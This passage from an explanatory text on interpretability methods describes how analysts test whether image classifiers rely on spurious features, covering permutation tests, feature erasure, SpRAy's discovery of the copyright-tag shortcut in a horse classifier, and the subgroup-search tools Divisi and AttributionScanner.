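All 25 photographs left at the end of the drill-down had tags, but across the whole dataset only 75% of the photographs with bright corners have tags. More importantly, only 30 of the 80 tagged photographs have a bright corner. Selecting high horse scores had excluded most of the other 50. The analyst should therefore claim that the network sometimes responds to the tag, not that it always does.

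A count can't separate the tag from whatever else comes with it. If all the tagged photographs come from one photographer who prefers close-ups, they may have high scores because of the close-ups.

### Comparing with random subsets

To find out whether a result is unusual for a subset of its size, a program can draw many random subsets of that size from the same parent subset. If $T$ is the observed result and $T_1, \dots, T_R$ are the results for $R$ random subsets, the p-value is

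$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T\}}{R+1}$$

Suppose 30 of the 400 high-scoring photographs have tags. A random 25 of the 400 would include about two with tags on average, so the size of the subset can't explain why all 25 have one.

This comparison does not account for the search. In the pure-noise example, only about 2% of random groups of four have an average of at least 1.01, the value the search produced, so the analyst's group looks unusual. The program should instead shuffle the attributions among the photographs and repeat both selections, choosing the highest group each time. About half of these repeated searches end with an average of at least 1.01. However, a program can repeat a search only if the analyst followed a rule, and people often choose subsets because something caught their eye.

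Savvides and colleagues show how much this matters using air quality data. On 17 March 2004, the carbon monoxide level rose sharply between 7 and 9 in the morning. The rise had a p-value of 0.03 compared with the same two hours on other working days. But someone looking at the chart could have noticed an unusual rise at any time of day. When Savvides and colleagues corrected for all the two-hour intervals, the p-value was 0.67, meaning that about two thirds of ordinary days would contain some interval at least as unusual.

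### Changing the suspected feature

The checks so far concern patterns in the data. To find out whether the network uses a feature, the analyst has to change it and run the network again. If $\tilde{x}_n$ is photograph $x_n$ with the tag erased, the effect on the score is

$$\Delta_n = f(x_n) - f(\tilde{x}_n)$$

Any edit to a picture can change the network's score, so the analyst should also erase a patch of the same size from another corner. If erasing the tag lowers the score by 3 on average and erasing the other patch lowers it by 0.2, the score depends on the tag. The analyst can also add the tag to pictures without horses and check whether the score rises.

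Removing the feature a model is supposed to use can be just as informative. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, describes how Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays. Some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well with the lungs covered, which suggests they relied on something other than signs of disease.

An edit that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. In the two-feature model from an earlier section, the output is high whenever A or B is present. Removing A from a sample that has both leaves the output high, even though the model uses A. The analyst would have to remove both features, or test samples that have only A.

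### How researchers checked the real horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared the classifier that relied on the copyright tag with another classifier on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

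One classifier was a neural network. The other, which relied on the tag, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The network scored 81.6% for horses and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5% on average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others. Nobody could have told from these scores that the two worked differently.

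Researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps. To search whole datasets for such faults, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which works in four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph in a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the attributions in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
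4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few links to other heatmaps.

The last step uses a matrix $W$, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap, the graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal 0 is the number of completely separate groups. For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so SpRAy looks for a few eigenvalues near 0 followed by a jump. The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$ that works the same way.

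For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The researchers looked at the heatmaps and photographs in each group and found that the classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The network's heatmaps formed a single group.

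Editing photographs confirmed that the tag could decide the Fisher vector classifier's result. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the classifier label it a horse. The effect also appeared in unedited photographs, where the classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present.

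Such a comparison of groups is not enough to show whether a classifier uses the hurdles. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles. This may be because they used the hurdles, or because such photographs often show a horse from the front in mid-jump. The network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdle. Erasing the hurdles would test directly whether the classifiers use them.

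SpRAy uncovered a new fault, this time in how the neural network recognised aeroplanes. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by copying the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips. One group of heatmaps was bright along these strips, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

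They tested the finding by preparing the images in five other ways, all of which lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise in the strips lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. The drop with noise is weak evidence by itself, because noise adds a distraction as well as removing the blue. Sky-blue strips also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes, which is more convincing evidence.

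Although the case is now old, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that models with such faults are common in safety-critical medical tasks. The added coughs are a recent parallel, but because the researchers planted them, that experiment can show only whether an explanation locates a known fault, not whether an analyst would discover an unknown one.

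### Does a subset stand out among the alternatives?

An analyst who finds a subset by hand doesn't know how many others are equally unusual. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*, present a tool that searches a table for groups with, for example, a high error rate. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are already over 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions, so Divisi does not try them all:

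1. It picks 100 rows at random.
2. For each row, it scores every single condition that the row meets.
3. It keeps the 50 best conditions by each scoring function, extends each with every further condition that the row meets, and scores the results.
4. It repeats this until the rules have three conditions, and discards groups that make up less than 1% of the data.

The user can change all these numbers. The search can find only groups that contain at least one of the chosen rows. The chance that a group contains one is over 99% if the group makes up 5% of the data, but 22% if it is as rare as the 25 horse photographs. With the default settings, Divisi would discard a group that small anyway. An analyst looking for rare faults should lower the minimum size and have the tool pick only rows with the outcome of interest.

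Users can also enter their own rule and see how it ranks among the automatic results. In the user study, one participant expected delays to be the main reason airline passengers were dissatisfied. Delays were not prominent in the results, so the participant entered a rule for long departure delays and compared it with the rest of the list.

Another score guards against the drill-down fallacy by dividing a group's outcome rate by the highest rate in any broader group. Sivaraman and colleagues used Divisi to look for language-model prompts for which both recorded answers were unsafe. Both answers were unsafe for 84% of prompts that contained words from both a "law enforcement" word group and a "law" word group. The rate was 80% for the "law enforcement" words alone and 52% for the "law" words alone. The score is therefore 84/80, or 1.05, so combining the two word groups adds little.

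Thirteen data scientists each used Divisi for about an hour on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. All of them quickly identified groups with high dissatisfaction and groups for which a model made many errors, and several were surprised by what they found. The study did not compare Divisi with another tool or measure whether the findings were true. Five participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations, which Divisi gave them no way to check.

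As one safeguard, the tool searches one part of the data and calculates the figures on the screen from another. But users re-rank and edit the groups while looking at those figures, so they consult the second part repeatedly. A final test therefore needs a third part that the tool never displays. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that testing too many groups can produce false positives, especially in small datasets.

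### Searching images without labels

Divisi needs columns with a clear meaning, which photographs lack. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, group images by what the network responds to instead. An image network stores a list of activations $F_{ij}$ for each position in a coarse grid over the image. Their tool weights each list by the attribution $W_{ij}$ of that position and adds them up:

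$$F_W = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,F_{ij}$$

The weights add up to 1. If two positions have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 4) and the weights 0.75 and 0.25, the result is (1.5, 1). AttributionScanner places images with similar results near each other on a map and divides the map into clusters. For each cluster, it generates a picture of the pattern the images share. The user marks whether the network relies on the right or the wrong features in a cluster, and the tool extends these labels to nearby clusters as probabilities.

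One test used a classifier that detected grey hair in a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. It was 98% accurate, but the clusters showed that it sometimes relied on the mouth, the eyes or the background. In one cluster where it relied on the background, its accuracy was only 72%. This test resembles the horse case more closely than the cough example does, because nobody had planted these faults.

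In the other test, the researchers knew the fault in advance. The dataset shows water birds and land birds, and 95% of the training images have the matching background. The researchers retrained the classifier after adding noise to the misleading regions in the clusters that the tool had flagged. They then measured its accuracy with noise over the background or over the bird:

| Bird classifier | Unaltered images | Noise over the background | Noise over the bird |
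|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Retrained | 90.4% | 87.4% | 77.9% |

Obscuring the bird reduced the original classifier's accuracy about as much as obscuring the background. After retraining, obscuring the bird did more harm, as it should. The retrained classifier was trained on images with noisy backgrounds, which may explain part of its advantage in the middle column, but not its higher accuracy on unaltered images. Ten machine learning experts who tried the tool were enthusiastic, but they already knew about the bird fault.

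A clustering algorithm of this kind returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the data has no real groups. Among 50 clusters, some will have low accuracy or look odd by chance. Large clusters can also hide rare faults. If about 200,000 photographs are split into 50 clusters, each cluster contains 4,000 on average, so 25 tagged photographs could easily go unnoticed in one. To check a suspicious cluster, the analyst can assign reserved photographs to the existing clusters without recalculating the clusters, see whether the same fault appears, and then edit the suspected feature in those photographs.
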